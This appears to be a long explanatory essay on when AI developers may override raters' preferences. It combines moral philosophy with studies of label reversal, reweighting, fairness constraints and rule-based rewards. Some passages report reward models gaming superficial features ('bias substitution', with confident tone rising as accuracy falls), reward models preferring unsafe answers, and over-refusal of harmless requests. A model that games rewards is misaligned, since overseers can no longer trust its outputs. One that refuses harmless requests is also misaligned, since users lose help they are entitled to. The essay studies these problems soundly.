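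Dworkin distinguishes personal preferences, about what goods or opportunities one enjoys oneself, from external preferences, about what other people should get. A sick person's wish for medicine is personal, while a healthy racist's wish that white patients get it first is external. If officials count the racist's wish, a Black patient's chance of treatment depends partly on how much other people respect him, and officials no longer treat him as an equal. Dworkin also objects to counting external preferences with kinder motives. If non-swimmers vote for a pool because they admire athletes, each swimmer benefits from someone else's preference as well as his own, which Dworkin calls double counting. Since prejudice also shapes personal preferences, such as whom people want as classmates, he argues that it is unfair to use preferences to justify disadvantaging a group that faces prejudice, unless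 the same disadvantage would have been justified without the prejudice.

Critics thought this excluded too much. In a letter to the magazine, a New York lawyer named Winger pointed out that arguments for welfare programmes and charity also depend on external preferences. Chang reports that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that ignoring external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. Chang agrees that calling these preferences double counting assumes what Dworkin needed to prove.

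Dworkin's essay contains a possible answer to Winger. It separates arguments that a policy satisfies more preferences from arguments that it makes society more just, and the second kind doesn't depend on what people prefer. A government could therefore support the poor because it is fair to do so. But developers who justify a choice as fair whatever people prefer can't also present it as something they learned from raters.

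A bigger difficulty in applying Dworkin's exclusion to preference data is that hired raters mostly judge what a model should say to other people, so nearly all their preferences are external. Excluding those preferences would leave mainly users' votes on their own conversations. A narrower test, which Chang attributes to C. Edwin Baker, excludes external preferences only when they deny that people have equal worth. It would exclude contempt for speakers of a dialect but not a general dislike of swearing. But it would miss some views that many developers would want to exclude, such as the belief that certain jobs are immoral for women, which someone can hold without thinking women are worth less.

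Sen was concerned with people's private choices. In their introduction, Sen and Williams imagine a Mr A who doesn't want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. The strength of his second wish doesn't make it more important, because he may have a right to decide what he reads but not what she reads. The Stanford textbook calls preferences like this "nosy".

Sen also proved that respecting such rights can conflict with what everyone prefers. Suppose there is only one copy of the book. Mr A would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Ms B have it. Ms B would like to read it, but would rather he had to, because that would amuse her. If each decides whether to read it, he won't and she will, yet both would prefer that he read it instead. Chang would let people give up such rights by agreement, so that Mr A could take the book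 to keep it from her. Raters and users never meet, so they can't make such a bargain. If the user's right to read comes first, even a unanimous vote wouldn't give the developer enough reason to refuse her.

Sen's example works because nothing in it suggests that Ms B's reading will hurt anyone. The protection for what people read weakens when a response would help its reader injure someone else, as instructions for making a poison might. Developers will disagree about which responses would do this, but a rater's disgust at what a stranger is reading is not evidence that a response would.

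### Who chooses what to leave out

The political philosopher Robert Goodin calls the general practice "laundering preferences". As Chang explains, officials apply "input filters" that remove certain kinds of desire before adding up the rest. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane have proposed screening the public's moral preferences before using them to guide policy.

Anyone who controls the filter can influence the result, and may do so by labeling opposing views as prejudice. Goodin replies that the reasons for filtering should come from the reasons for counting preferences at all. If a developer collects votes because everyone matters equally, it already has a reason to discount a vote that depends on some people mattering less. Chang doesn't think this is a proof. A utilitarian could reject Nazism and still count the preferences of Nazis without contradiction. But policy would then depend partly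 on how popular Nazism was, which Chang considers awkward for someone who thinks Nazism is false.

Goodin's reply is weaker when the developer has other reasons for collecting votes. A company that only wants to please its customers can't use that aim to justify discounting contemptuous votes, since contempt may please some customers. It needs a moral premise of its own and should admit to having one. It can then check whether it applies the premise consistently. A company that discounts votes based on contempt for Muslims should also discount votes based on contempt for evangelical Christians or atheists, even when it would have liked the result of counting them.

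### Overriding people for their own good

Developers who override preferences also face the charge of paternalism. Chang quotes John Stuart Mill's principle that society may interfere with a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason.

The charge of paternalism rarely fits when the raters are paid contractors. A contractor is judging what a chatbot should tell strangers rather than making choices about her own life, so a developer who changes her label hasn't restricted her liberty. The charge fits much better when people vote on answers to their own questions, as visitors to LMArena do, because the developer is then overriding their judgment about what they want to read.

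For Harsanyi, a correction can respect people if it serves aims they already have. In work that Chang cites, he allowed such corrections when the person would approve after learning of the mistake and its likely consequences. Someone who votes for a confident but wrong answer about antibiotics wants to get well, and would probably be glad of the correction. But someone who knowingly enjoys flattery has made no such mistake. A developer might still decline to build a flattering product, as a newspaper might decline to print horoscopes, but it shouldn't claim to be giving him what he really wants.

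A refusal also isn't coercion. Mill was writing about power exercised over people against their will, and a user who dislikes one chatbot can often try another. This reply is weaker if there are few alternatives or they all refuse the same things.

Many cases also involve other people. The Stanford textbook asks whether an AI system that helps academics review papers should help a harsh reviewer be consistently harsh or nudge him towards constructive comments. Nudging him for his own good would be paternalistic, but his reviews also affect the researchers whose papers he reviews, and they didn't choose his style.

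### Six questions to ask before overriding

The following questions combine Coyne's roles with the philosophical tests. The list is a synthesis, and none of the writers above proposed it.

1. **What standard were the raters meant to apply, and in what role?** An influence can only be irrelevant to some standard, so this has to come first. If raters were extending the developer's judgment, it may correct any departure from that judgment, and the remaining questions help to test whether the judgment itself is sound. If they had authority, it must keep to the limits it announced.
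2. **Is there evidence that something irrelevant influenced them?** A matched pair or a randomised change in instructions can supply it. Dislike of the result can't.
3. **Would the raters endorse that influence if they knew about it?** If they disown it, the correction serves their own standard. If they endorse it, the developer needs a rule they had agreed to follow or a moral objection such as Harsanyi's or Dworkin's.
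4. **Who bears the harm?** The developer should consider the harm from leaving the judgment in place and the harm from overriding it, including harm to people who were never raters or users.
5. **Do reasonable people still disagree?** The relevant people are informed and attentive, and their views don't depend on contempt for anyone.
6. **Would a milder remedy work?** The developer might explain an unfamiliar phrase, ask a clearer question or stop using the data for a purpose it doesn't suit.

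A developer can use these questions to justify an override in two ways. It can argue that the judgments are biased, which depends mainly on questions 2 and 3, or that following those judgments would wrongly hurt someone, which depends on questions 4 and 5 and doesn't require any bias. The developer should say which argument it is making, because it is inaccurate to call people biased when they are merely willing to accept a risk.

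### Dialect that raters call offensive

Suppose raters mark a harmless post as offensive because its author wrote it in African American English (AAE). If the standard is whether the author was hostile, the raters have made a factual mistake. Workers in an experiment by Sap and colleagues found AAE tweets less offensive when told the likely dialect, which is evidence that something distorts ratings made without that information. Raters who change their minds after an explanation no longer stand by their earlier judgment. The biased ratings mainly harm AAE speakers, whose posts a filter may remove, but an override could also do harm if it taught the model to overlook real abuse in AAE. Reasonable people disagree about some reclaimed slurs, but few would say that grammar alone can make a greeting offensive. The developer should first try the milder remedy of explaining the dialect to raters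 or hiring raters who know it, and override only the mistakes that remain.

The answer is less clear if the standard is what the community finds offensive, as Coyne recommends. Suppose most people in a town take offence at AAE. Raters who report this are correct, and on the evidence model the developer should believe them. Under Dworkin's test, the developer still can't use the result against AAE speakers, because without the prejudice there would be no reason to. His imaginary admissions officers were in the same position, since they accurately predicted other people's prejudice. The developer can therefore keep the ratings as a description of how the town reacts, but shouldn't train a model to score AAE lower. It should also check which community it measured, since AAE speakers have standards of offensiveness too.

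A vote by a panel with real authority would be harder still to override. If a representative panel decided that the model should treat AAE as offensive, the developer would have to break its agreement or carry out an unfair decision. It can avoid this choice only by stating in advance that no vote may lower a group's standing. Without such a limit, Coyne's requirement that a verdict be a reasonable view of harmfulness gives the developer some grounds to refuse, but the developer would then be judging what is reasonable, which it had asked the panel to do.

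AAE speakers may also accept the lower scores, which would count against an override on the third question. Sen and Williams caution that people sometimes don't want what they have learned not to expect, and argue that a fair deal can matter even to someone who doesn't specifically desire it. Still, a developer who dismissed AAE speakers' preference for standard English on this ground alone would be claiming to know their interests better than they do. The developer would need evidence that they would choose differently if they thought a good chatbot in AAE was possible.

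### Mockery of a religion

In a hypothetical case, a user asks for a comic sketch that mocks a religion's food rules, and 70 of 100 raters prefer a response that refuses. The wording of the raters' task matters a great deal. Coyne distinguishes asking whether a response is offensive from asking whether it is so offensive that the system shouldn't be able to produce it. The 70 raters could be right that the sketch would offend believers, but that wouldn't settle whether the model should write it. The second question resembles the political controversies for which Coyne favours authority.

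The developer then tests the same sketch about another religion, and only 40 of 100 raters prefer the refusal. The raters may be favouring their own faith, or they may think mockery is worse when its targets already face attacks in the street. Raters who held that second view would endorse the difference and could defend it, while raters who found they were protecting only their own religion might be embarrassed.

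The philosophical tests give conflicting results. To see how much they conflict, suppose that of the 70 raters who preferred the refusal, 60 object to anyone reading the sketch and 10 don't want to see it themselves. Of the 30 who preferred the sketch, 20 would enjoy reading it and 10 liked it because they despise the worshippers.

| Votes the developer excludes | For refusing | For the sketch | Share for refusing |
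|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Malicious ones (Harsanyi) | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Malicious ones and those about what others read (Dworkin, Sen) | 10 | 20 | 33% |

Changing the test reverses the result, even though the developer has found no factual mistake. A believer who wants sacred things treated with respect holds a considered value, and so does a satirist who thinks no belief should be exempt from satire. The harm also depends on how a sketch is used. A sketch that one person reads at home affects hardly anyone else, while hundreds of copies sent to a small congregation could frighten people.

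The developer therefore has a weak case for calling either side biased. Before overriding anyone, it could try milder remedies, such as allowing jokes about doctrines while refusing abuse of worshippers, or treating a private request differently from a plan to target a congregation. If it wants one policy for everyone, it can adopt one as an editorial decision and take responsibility for it, but it shouldn't claim that the policy corrects the raters' errors.

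### Votes against refusing dangerous requests

LMArena's visitors tend to vote against refusals, even when the request is unsafe, but their votes are evidence only of what they found useful. They were not chosen to represent the public, and the task gives them no authority over safety rules.

A rater's vote may be free of bias. Someone who asks how to make a poison and votes against the refusal may have understood both responses perfectly, and would endorse the reason for the vote. The developer can't override that vote on grounds of bias, but may still be justified in doing so on grounds of harm. If the instructions would help someone to kill, the potential victims have far more at stake than the rater, and they had no vote. Mill's principle allows interference to prevent harm to others, so a refusal on these grounds isn't paternalistic. Reasonable people can't disagree about whether to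 help a poisoner, but they can disagree about how much detail in a chemistry answer is dangerous. On that question, the developer should give more weight to toxicologists than to a popular vote.

Careful people disagree, however, about whether to answer a request that endangers only the person asking, such as the question about combining two recreational drugs. A developer that reverses votes for such answers is being paternalistic unless it can show that these users have misunderstood the risk or that someone else is likely to get hurt. It may have other reasons to refuse, including its legal position, but those don't make the votes mistaken.

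The mildest remedy is to stop using these votes to decide when a model should refuse, and to ask suitable raters directly instead. The votes can still inform the model's tone and clarity on ordinary subjects. Movva and colleagues went further and reversed votes against refusals. That can be justified when the user asked for help hurting someone, but reversing a vote for the comic interview with a plane-crash survivor would protect nobody.

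## Correcting labels, weights and rewards

A developer can override its raters by reversing or deleting labels, giving some votes less weight, adding its own comparisons, or changing how the reward model learns. Researchers have used each of these methods to bring models closer to a chosen standard. Some of these corrections caused new problems, including a few that ordinary benchmarks would miss.

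### Reversing or deleting labels

The most direct correction is to swap the chosen and rejected responses. Movva and colleagues did this to LMArena votes against refusals, reversing the labels on up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They then trained a small reward model, based on Llama-3.2-3B, on the edited data and another on the original votes for comparison.

They then tested both on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. On its safety questions, the reward model trained on the original votes was right only 8.9% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so the model had learned to prefer unsafe responses. Reversing 1,000 labels raised the score to 46.2%. Scores on the other parts of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

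The benchmark's answer key reflects a view about which requests a model should refuse, and Movva and colleagues reversed the labels to impose much the same view. The higher score therefore shows that the override worked, but not that it was right. Someone who thinks models refuse too much would object to the answer key and the override for the same reason. A reward model that preferred every refusal, even unreasonable ones, would score perfectly wherever the key calls for a refusal.

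The corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. One likely reason is that LMArena's visitors also favoured sexual content when neither response refused. This preference didn't change when Movva and colleagues removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal (8.8% of the data), so reversing votes about refusals can't be expected to remove it.

Movva and colleagues also recalculated LMArena's leaderboard, which rates each model by its wins and losses. After the reversals, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. A 112-point gain is large, because a model with that lead over another should win about 66% of their comparisons. The new ranking is more useful to someone who wants a model that refuses dangerous requests. But it no longer shows which models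 LMArena's visitors preferred, so anyone who publishes it should say what changed.

Deleting a vote is a milder correction than reversing it. Suppose 100 raters compare a refusal with a compliant answer, and 70 prefer the compliant one, including 20 who do so for reasons the developer rejects. Deleting those 20 votes treats them as uninformative and leaves 50 against 30, or 62.5% for compliance. Reversing them counts them as support for the refusal, which those raters voted against, and produces a tie.

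*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested deletion on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets. The researchers trained a reward model on the data and used a sparse autoencoder to find features in its internal activity. GPT-4o rated how closely the features related to safety, and the researchers kept 32 of them. They used these to score how much safer the chosen response in each pair was than the rejected one, deleted the lowest-scoring pairs, and trained a new reward model on the rest.

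The gains were small. Deleting 4% of the pairs raised safety accuracy on the original RewardBench from 92.3% to 94.2% for a 1-billion-parameter model, and from 94.9% to 96.5% for a 3-billion-parameter one. Deleting 10% raised it less, to 93.4% and 95.8%. Shi and colleagues think heavier deletion also removes rare borderline cases that a reward model needs to learn from. That is plausible, but deleting pairs at random moved the smaller model's score by as much as 1.1 points, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

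### Giving doubtful votes less weight

A developer can also keep every label but give some less weight in training. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) applied this to reasoning errors that psychologists have studied for decades. In one example, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most then say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

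The method starts with an AI judge, which reads each comparison and estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects such an error. A formula turns D into a weight w between 0 and 1:

w = sigmoid(k × (θ - D)).

The threshold θ sets how suspicious a choice must be before its weight falls below one half, and k sets how sharply the weight falls around that point. The weight then enters the Bradley-Terry model:

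P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w × (r_A - r_B)).

Suppose k is 10, θ is 0.5, and 75 of 100 raters give the impossible answer about Linda. If the judge assigns those choices a D of 0.9, each gets a weight of about 0.02. If it assigns the 25 correct choices a D of 0.1, each gets a weight of about 0.98. When the two answers start with equal scores, each vote changes the gap between them in proportion to its weight. The 75 wrong votes have a combined weight of about 1.3 and the 25 right ones about 24.6, so the correct answer ends up with the higher score.

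This works only because the judge assesses the choice, not the question. If it had marked the whole question as confusing, votes for both answers would have lost equal weight and the wrong answer would still have won. The reward model would even have estimated a larger gap in that answer's favour, because a 75-to-25 vote from unreliable raters implies a bigger underlying difference than the same vote from reliable ones.

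Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 multiple-choice problems, each with a least biased answer that they counted as correct. They simulated the raters by marking the biased answer as preferred in a set share of the labels. The judge was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used it to train a language model. The table shows how often the trained language model gave the correct answer. Before training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

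| Biased labels for each correct one | All votes weighted equally | Doubtful votes weighted less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With equal weights, a three-to-one majority for the wrong answer nearly eliminated the right one. Weighting by suspicion prevented this, and accuracy on a separate test of truthfulness didn't fall significantly. How well the method worked depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 types of error that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 points higher than with equal weights. For the four types where the judge's accuracy was below 55%, close to guessing, the gain was at most one point.

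These results don't carry over easily to prejudice. Every problem had an answer that the researchers could treat as correct, and they left out examples of stereotyping because they consider it a social bias, not a cognitive one. Judges may also share the prejudice they are supposed to detect. Most of the language models that Törnberg tested were more likely to call a message toxic when it was in African American English (AAE), so a judge like them might give a prejudiced vote full weight. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it may be paternalistic for a model to decide which choices people really meant, but they reply that they intervene only where decades of experiments have found that people choose less rationally. A developer correcting views about dialect or religion couldn't make that claim.

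### Why removing noise can strengthen a prejudice

A developer that doesn't know which labels are wrong may still be able to estimate how many are. If each label has the same probability ε of being accidentally reversed, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this correction for direct preference optimization (DPO):

corrected loss = [(1 - ε) × (loss with the recorded label) - ε × (loss with the label reversed)] / (1 - 2ε).

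When ε is 0, this is the ordinary loss. Over many random flips, the second term cancels the effect of the wrong labels on average. When ε reaches one half, the denominator is zero, because labels reversed half the time contain no information. The guide puts most real noise rates between 5% and 20%. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) reported that models trained with a loss designed for noisy labels did significantly better than those trained with ordinary DPO.

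The correction removes accidents, but it leaves prejudice in place and makes its effect larger. Suppose raters reject the AAE reply 60% of the time, and 20% of labels are random flips. If p is the share who meant to reject it, then 0.8p + 0.2(1 - p) = 0.6, which gives

p = (0.6 - 0.2) / (1 - 0.4), or about 67%.

Random flips pull every vote towards 50%, so correcting for them moves it further away. The corrected figure describes the raters' intentions more accurately, but if prejudice led them to reject the reply, the reward model now learns more of that prejudice. With a penalty β of 0.25 and a starting model equally likely to use or avoid AAE, the trained model would avoid AAE about 94% of the time, up from 84% without the correction. Overestimating the noise inflates the corrected figure further, and a developer that assumed a flip rate of 35% would calculate that 83% of raters meant to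 reject the reply.

To reduce the prejudice, the developer needs to estimate how much, and in which direction, dialect itself shifts the vote. Suppose it collects counterfactual pairs with the same content in both dialects, and raters reject the AAE version 58% of the time. These labels also contain accidental flips, so the corrected figure is (0.58 - 0.2)/0.6, or 63%. In log-odds, the dialect effect is 0.55 and the original corrected vote is 0.69. Subtracting the dialect effect from the vote leaves 0.15, or a 54% vote against the reply, which real differences in content might explain.

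Both figures need the same noise correction. Without it, the counterfactual pairs give a dialect effect of only 0.32, and subtracting that from 0.69 leaves 59% of the adjusted vote against the reply. If the developer overestimated the effect and subtracted, say, 0.9, only 45% of the adjusted vote would be against the reply, and the reward model would learn to favour AAE for its own sake. The subtraction also assumes that dialect has the same effect on every kind of prompt, which the developer would need to check.

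### Adding pairs that isolate the bias

A developer can write new preference pairs that teach the reward model not to reward a feature, instead of adjusting existing labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

They first measured how often four reward models disagreed with people. GPT-4o rewrote a response to add one of the features, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions were GPT-4o rewrites. People compared 100 such pairs for each feature, with three votes on each pair. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with the majority vote more than half the time.

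To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues searched the reward models' training data for pairs in which neither response had the feature. They had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response and left the preferred one unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on these new pairs, mixed with ordinary ones from LMArena. The table shows how much the disagreement with people changed.

| Feature | Change in disagreement (points) |
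|---|---|
| Vagueness | -22.8 |
| Jargon | -17.1 |
| Length | -3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But disagreement rose for flattery and lists, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to over-correction. The original reward models already chose flattering responses less often than people did, and lists about as often. The new pairs made the models choose both less often. With only 100 test pairs for each feature, the increases of 4 or 5 points could also be partly due to chance.

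Whether less flattery counts as over-correction depends on what the developer is aiming for. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured success by what a majority of people preferred, and people chose the flattering version about half the time. A developer that considers flattery harmful might be happy with a reward model that favors it less often than people do. But the developer would then be imposing its own standard, and couldn't claim that the change made the model better at predicting human preferences.

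The design of the pairs may also contribute. In all the new pairs, the feature appears only in the losing response. This teaches the reward model that jargon is bad, when it may only need to learn that jargon is irrelevant. A developer who tried to stop a reward model from penalizing AAE by putting standard English in every losing response would teach it to penalize standard English. A more neutral set would have the better response in AAE in half of the pairs and the worse response in AAE in the other half.

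### Adding a fairness constraint

The corrections so far change the data or the weight of each vote. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, leave the labels alone and add a condition to the reward model's training. Each comparison needs a record of the groups involved, such as the rater's sex or the group that a prompt mentions. The training objective is then

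usual loss + λ × (amount by which the gap between groups exceeds a tolerance).

The usual loss falls as the reward model gets better at predicting the recorded choices. The gap is the difference between groups in the average probability that the reward model gives to the response people chose. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the sum of the loss and the gap weighted by λ, and raises λ while the gap is too large. When there are several groups, the researchers compare each one with a single reference group instead of comparing every pair, and each gap has its own λ.

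They tried three definitions of a fair reward model:

- Demographic parity requires the average probability to be about the same for every group.
- Equalized odds makes the same comparison twice, once for pairs that the reward model ranks as people did and once for pairs that it ranks the other way.
- Counterfactual fairness makes the comparison within each level of an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as a student's age. Despite the name, it doesn't involve changing someone's group and checking whether the score changes.

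Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, which records its raters' backgrounds, and tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Some questions are ambiguous, and the right answer to those is that nobody can tell. The bias score is positive if wrong answers tend to follow stereotypes and negative if they tend to contradict them. The table gives the scores on ambiguous questions.

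| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in every case, though equalized odds made little difference. Accuracy on the same questions fell by no more than about a point, and it rose for Phi-3-Mini. On questions where the context supplies the answer, Gemma and Qwen had scores slightly below zero, and all three constraints lowered them further, for example from -0.81 to -1.01. These changes are tiny, but a score further below zero isn't an improvement, even though the results table marks lower scores as better.

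In a second test, the language models wrote ten replies to prompts that mention people's identities, and the reward models picked one. With Gemma and the equalized-odds constraint, the selected replies were 19% as toxic as replies taken without selection. With the other two language models, they were more than 90% as toxic. The test can't distinguish a thoughtful reply from a bland one or a refusal, since none of them is toxic.

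Choi and colleagues also prove that a language model trained on the constrained reward will be at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward, apart from a small error. Part of that error shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size, so that part is about ten times as large when the group has 50 comparisons as when it has 5,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest for groups that the data barely covers.

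More fundamentally, the constraint won't remove a prejudice that the groups of raters share. It makes the reward model match people's choices about equally well for each group, whether or not those choices were prejudiced. If raters from every background reject AAE replies 80% of the time, a reward model that predicts each group's choices equally well satisfies demographic parity and learns the prejudice in full. A fairness constraint can help when the reward model serves one group of raters worse than another, which is the problem Li and colleagues tried to measure.

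### Replacing verdicts with written rules

Developers can also ask whether a response follows particular rules instead of which response is better overall. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticised and rewrote its own responses using written principles, and then judged which of two responses fitted a principle better. These judgments replaced human labels for harmlessness, while people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

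In its 2024 work on rule-based rewards, OpenAI divided a policy into short statements about a response, such as "it apologises" or "it lectures the user". A language model estimated whether each statement was true, and OpenAI added a weighted sum of these estimates to the reward model's score. Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to a refusal that lectures the user and 0.9 to one that doesn't. It predicts that raters would choose the lecture 57% of the time. A rule that subtracts 1 point for lecturing changes the scores to 0.2 and 0.9, which corresponds to raters choosing the lecture only 33% of the time.

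Both companies still use written rules in training. One advantage of rules over changing thousands of labels is that the developer can see which rule changed a score and revise it.

A model can still misapply a rule. For example, one told to ignore dialect when judging whether a message is hostile may treat African American English (AAE) as a sign of hostility. The developer should therefore test it with counterfactual pairs, messages that differ only in dialect.

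### When one bias replaces another

A correction can remove the bias it targets but make the model worse in another respect. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, produced this effect with a length penalty, a common remedy for long-windedness. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a strong reward model, subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response, and ran each version four times. The table compares the results for no penalty and the largest penalty.

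| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer that checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have called the correction a success. The penalty caused the damage, since training without it left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged.

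Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. Reward models tend to favour several superficial features at once. When a penalty stops one of them from raising the reward, training can still raise it through another. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and the reward model gives the remaining confident tone a high score. This explanation fits the results but may be incomplete, because confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15. The shorter answers may have left out reasoning that the model needed.

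A length penalty could also encourage flattery, although it had no significant effect on flattery in the training experiment. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault. The responses that sided with the author were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might favour them.

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated this way can always distinguish a successful correction from substitution or over-correction, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the collection. This is because training can move the language model towards responses outside the collection, and those responses depend on the starting model. The proof constructs cases in which the same corrected reward model, with the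 same test scores, has different effects on different starting models. It does not establish how common such cases are.

They also tested published corrections for length, and the average result for one of them was misleading. Across all responses to AlpacaEval's prompts, this correction cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter responses, and for three of those four, the link between length and reward was stronger than before the correction. On mathematics problems, all five favoured longer responses. In one case, choosing the response with the highest corrected reward lowered accuracy on these problems by 3.6 points.

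Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. True quality fell in some setting for five of them, though for two of those it fell only in Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another 12 reported better responses after training or selection but didn't measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on response quality. Few of the published results would therefore reveal a failed correction, but the review doesn't show that most corrections fail.

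### Over-correction and how to catch it

Lamparth and colleagues say a correction has gone too far if it lowers quality without increasing or decreasing another unwanted feature. Sometimes the correction is too strong, and a smaller one would work. In other cases, the feature being corrected contains useful information, and weakening the correction may not solve the problem. For example, long answers are sometimes better because they include something shorter ones omit.

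The same difficulty arises with words for identity groups. If a developer reverses many votes for hateful jokes about Muslims, the reward model may learn to give a lower score to any response that mentions Muslims. It may then score a refusal above an answer to a question about prayer times. The moderation systems that Sabadin and colleagues tested often failed to separate harmful from harmless uses of similar words. Those systems weren't trained with these corrections, so the result shows that the distinction is hard for models, but not that the corrections cause the failure.

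A developer can test for each kind of failure, but the tests differ:

| What may have gone wrong | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The reward model prefers refusing harmless requests | Score requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, separately from dangerous ones |
| It marks down any mention of a group | Compare hateful and harmless texts that use the same identity words |
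| It now favours the feature it used to penalise | Compare its choices with informed raters' choices on matched pairs, and look for errors in both directions |
| The AI judge can't recognise the bias | Label some examples of each type by hand and report the judge's accuracy for each |
| A noise correction has strengthened a prejudice | Measure the gap on counterfactual pairs before and after |
| All groups of raters share the prejudice | Use counterfactual pairs, since agreement rates for each group won't show it |
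| An average hides opposite errors | Calculate the feature's effect among responses to the same prompt |
| Another bias has replaced the original one | Train language models with and without the correction, then compare their responses for accuracy, length, confidence and flattery |

The last check takes the most resources. In a less demanding version, the developer has an existing language model write several responses to each prompt, then compares the responses that the old reward model scores highest with those that the new one scores highest. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the test with at least two unrelated starting models, because a correction that works with one may fail with another. A clean result covers only the features that the developer measured, so a model that passes on length, confidence and flattery could still have become more condescending.

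## Representing disagreement instead of correcting it

A developer who corrects raters' judgments treats some of them as mistaken and changes the training target for every user. For example, if raters marked down a reply because they misread its dialect, the developer fixes the reward model for everyone. When raters disagree because they hold different values, the developer can instead represent the disagreement, changing how the judgments are combined or which users receive which answer without treating any judgment as mistaken.

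Movva and colleagues corrected LMArena votes against refusals by reversing them, which changed the reward model for everyone. On another dataset, they represented disagreement by letting a preference about formatting vary from rater to rater. Representing disagreement can also be an override, because the model may learn something different from what the pooled votes would have taught it. The developer then has to defend a way of combining judgments, but doesn't have to claim that anyone's judgment was wrong.

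### Sixty mild preferences against forty strong ones

Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss," a prompt from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). Response A offers secular comfort, and response B offers comfort that draws on religious faith. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that 60 of 100 raters slightly prefer A and would each gain 1 unit of benefit from getting A instead of B. The other 40 strongly prefer B and would each gain 5 units from getting B instead of A. A majority vote chooses A, but B gives the greater total benefit, because the raters who prefer B would gain 40 × 5 = 200 units and those who prefer A would gain 60 × 1 = 60.

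The totals mean something only if one person's unit of benefit equals another's. A choice between A and B shows which response a rater prefers, but not by how much. A developer could ask for ratings out of ten, but one person's eight may be another's five, and people who know their ratings will count have a reason to exaggerate. In this example, B has the larger total as long as the 40 gain more than 60/40 = 1.5 units each, so the conclusion would change only if they had overstated their gains more than threefold. Adding gains also assumes that a large benefit to some people can make up for small losses to others, which many moral philosophers dispute.

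In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that standard preference learning ranks responses by Borda count when there is hidden context, meaning that something that affects raters' choices, such as their religion or income, is missing from the reward model's input. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each response by the share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. It doesn't add up how much raters gain from a response. If A and B are the only responses and 60% of raters prefer A, then A ranks higher however strongly the other 40% feel.

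A third response can reverse this. Suppose the developer adds response C, which is only a prayer, and collects the same number of comparisons for each pair. The 60 rank the responses A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

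B now gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to the bare prayer, although 60 raters still prefer A to B. How strongly the other 40 feel still has no effect. The 60 could make A win again by falsely claiming to prefer the bare prayer to B, which would lower B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters can have this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences.

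They also proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many there are. If the 40 gained only 1.2 units each from B, they would make the same choices, but B's total would be 48 and A's would be larger.

In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college applications, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. This saves the majority a little reading, but poorer students may not find out how to pay for college. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they don't conclude that strong preferences should always win.

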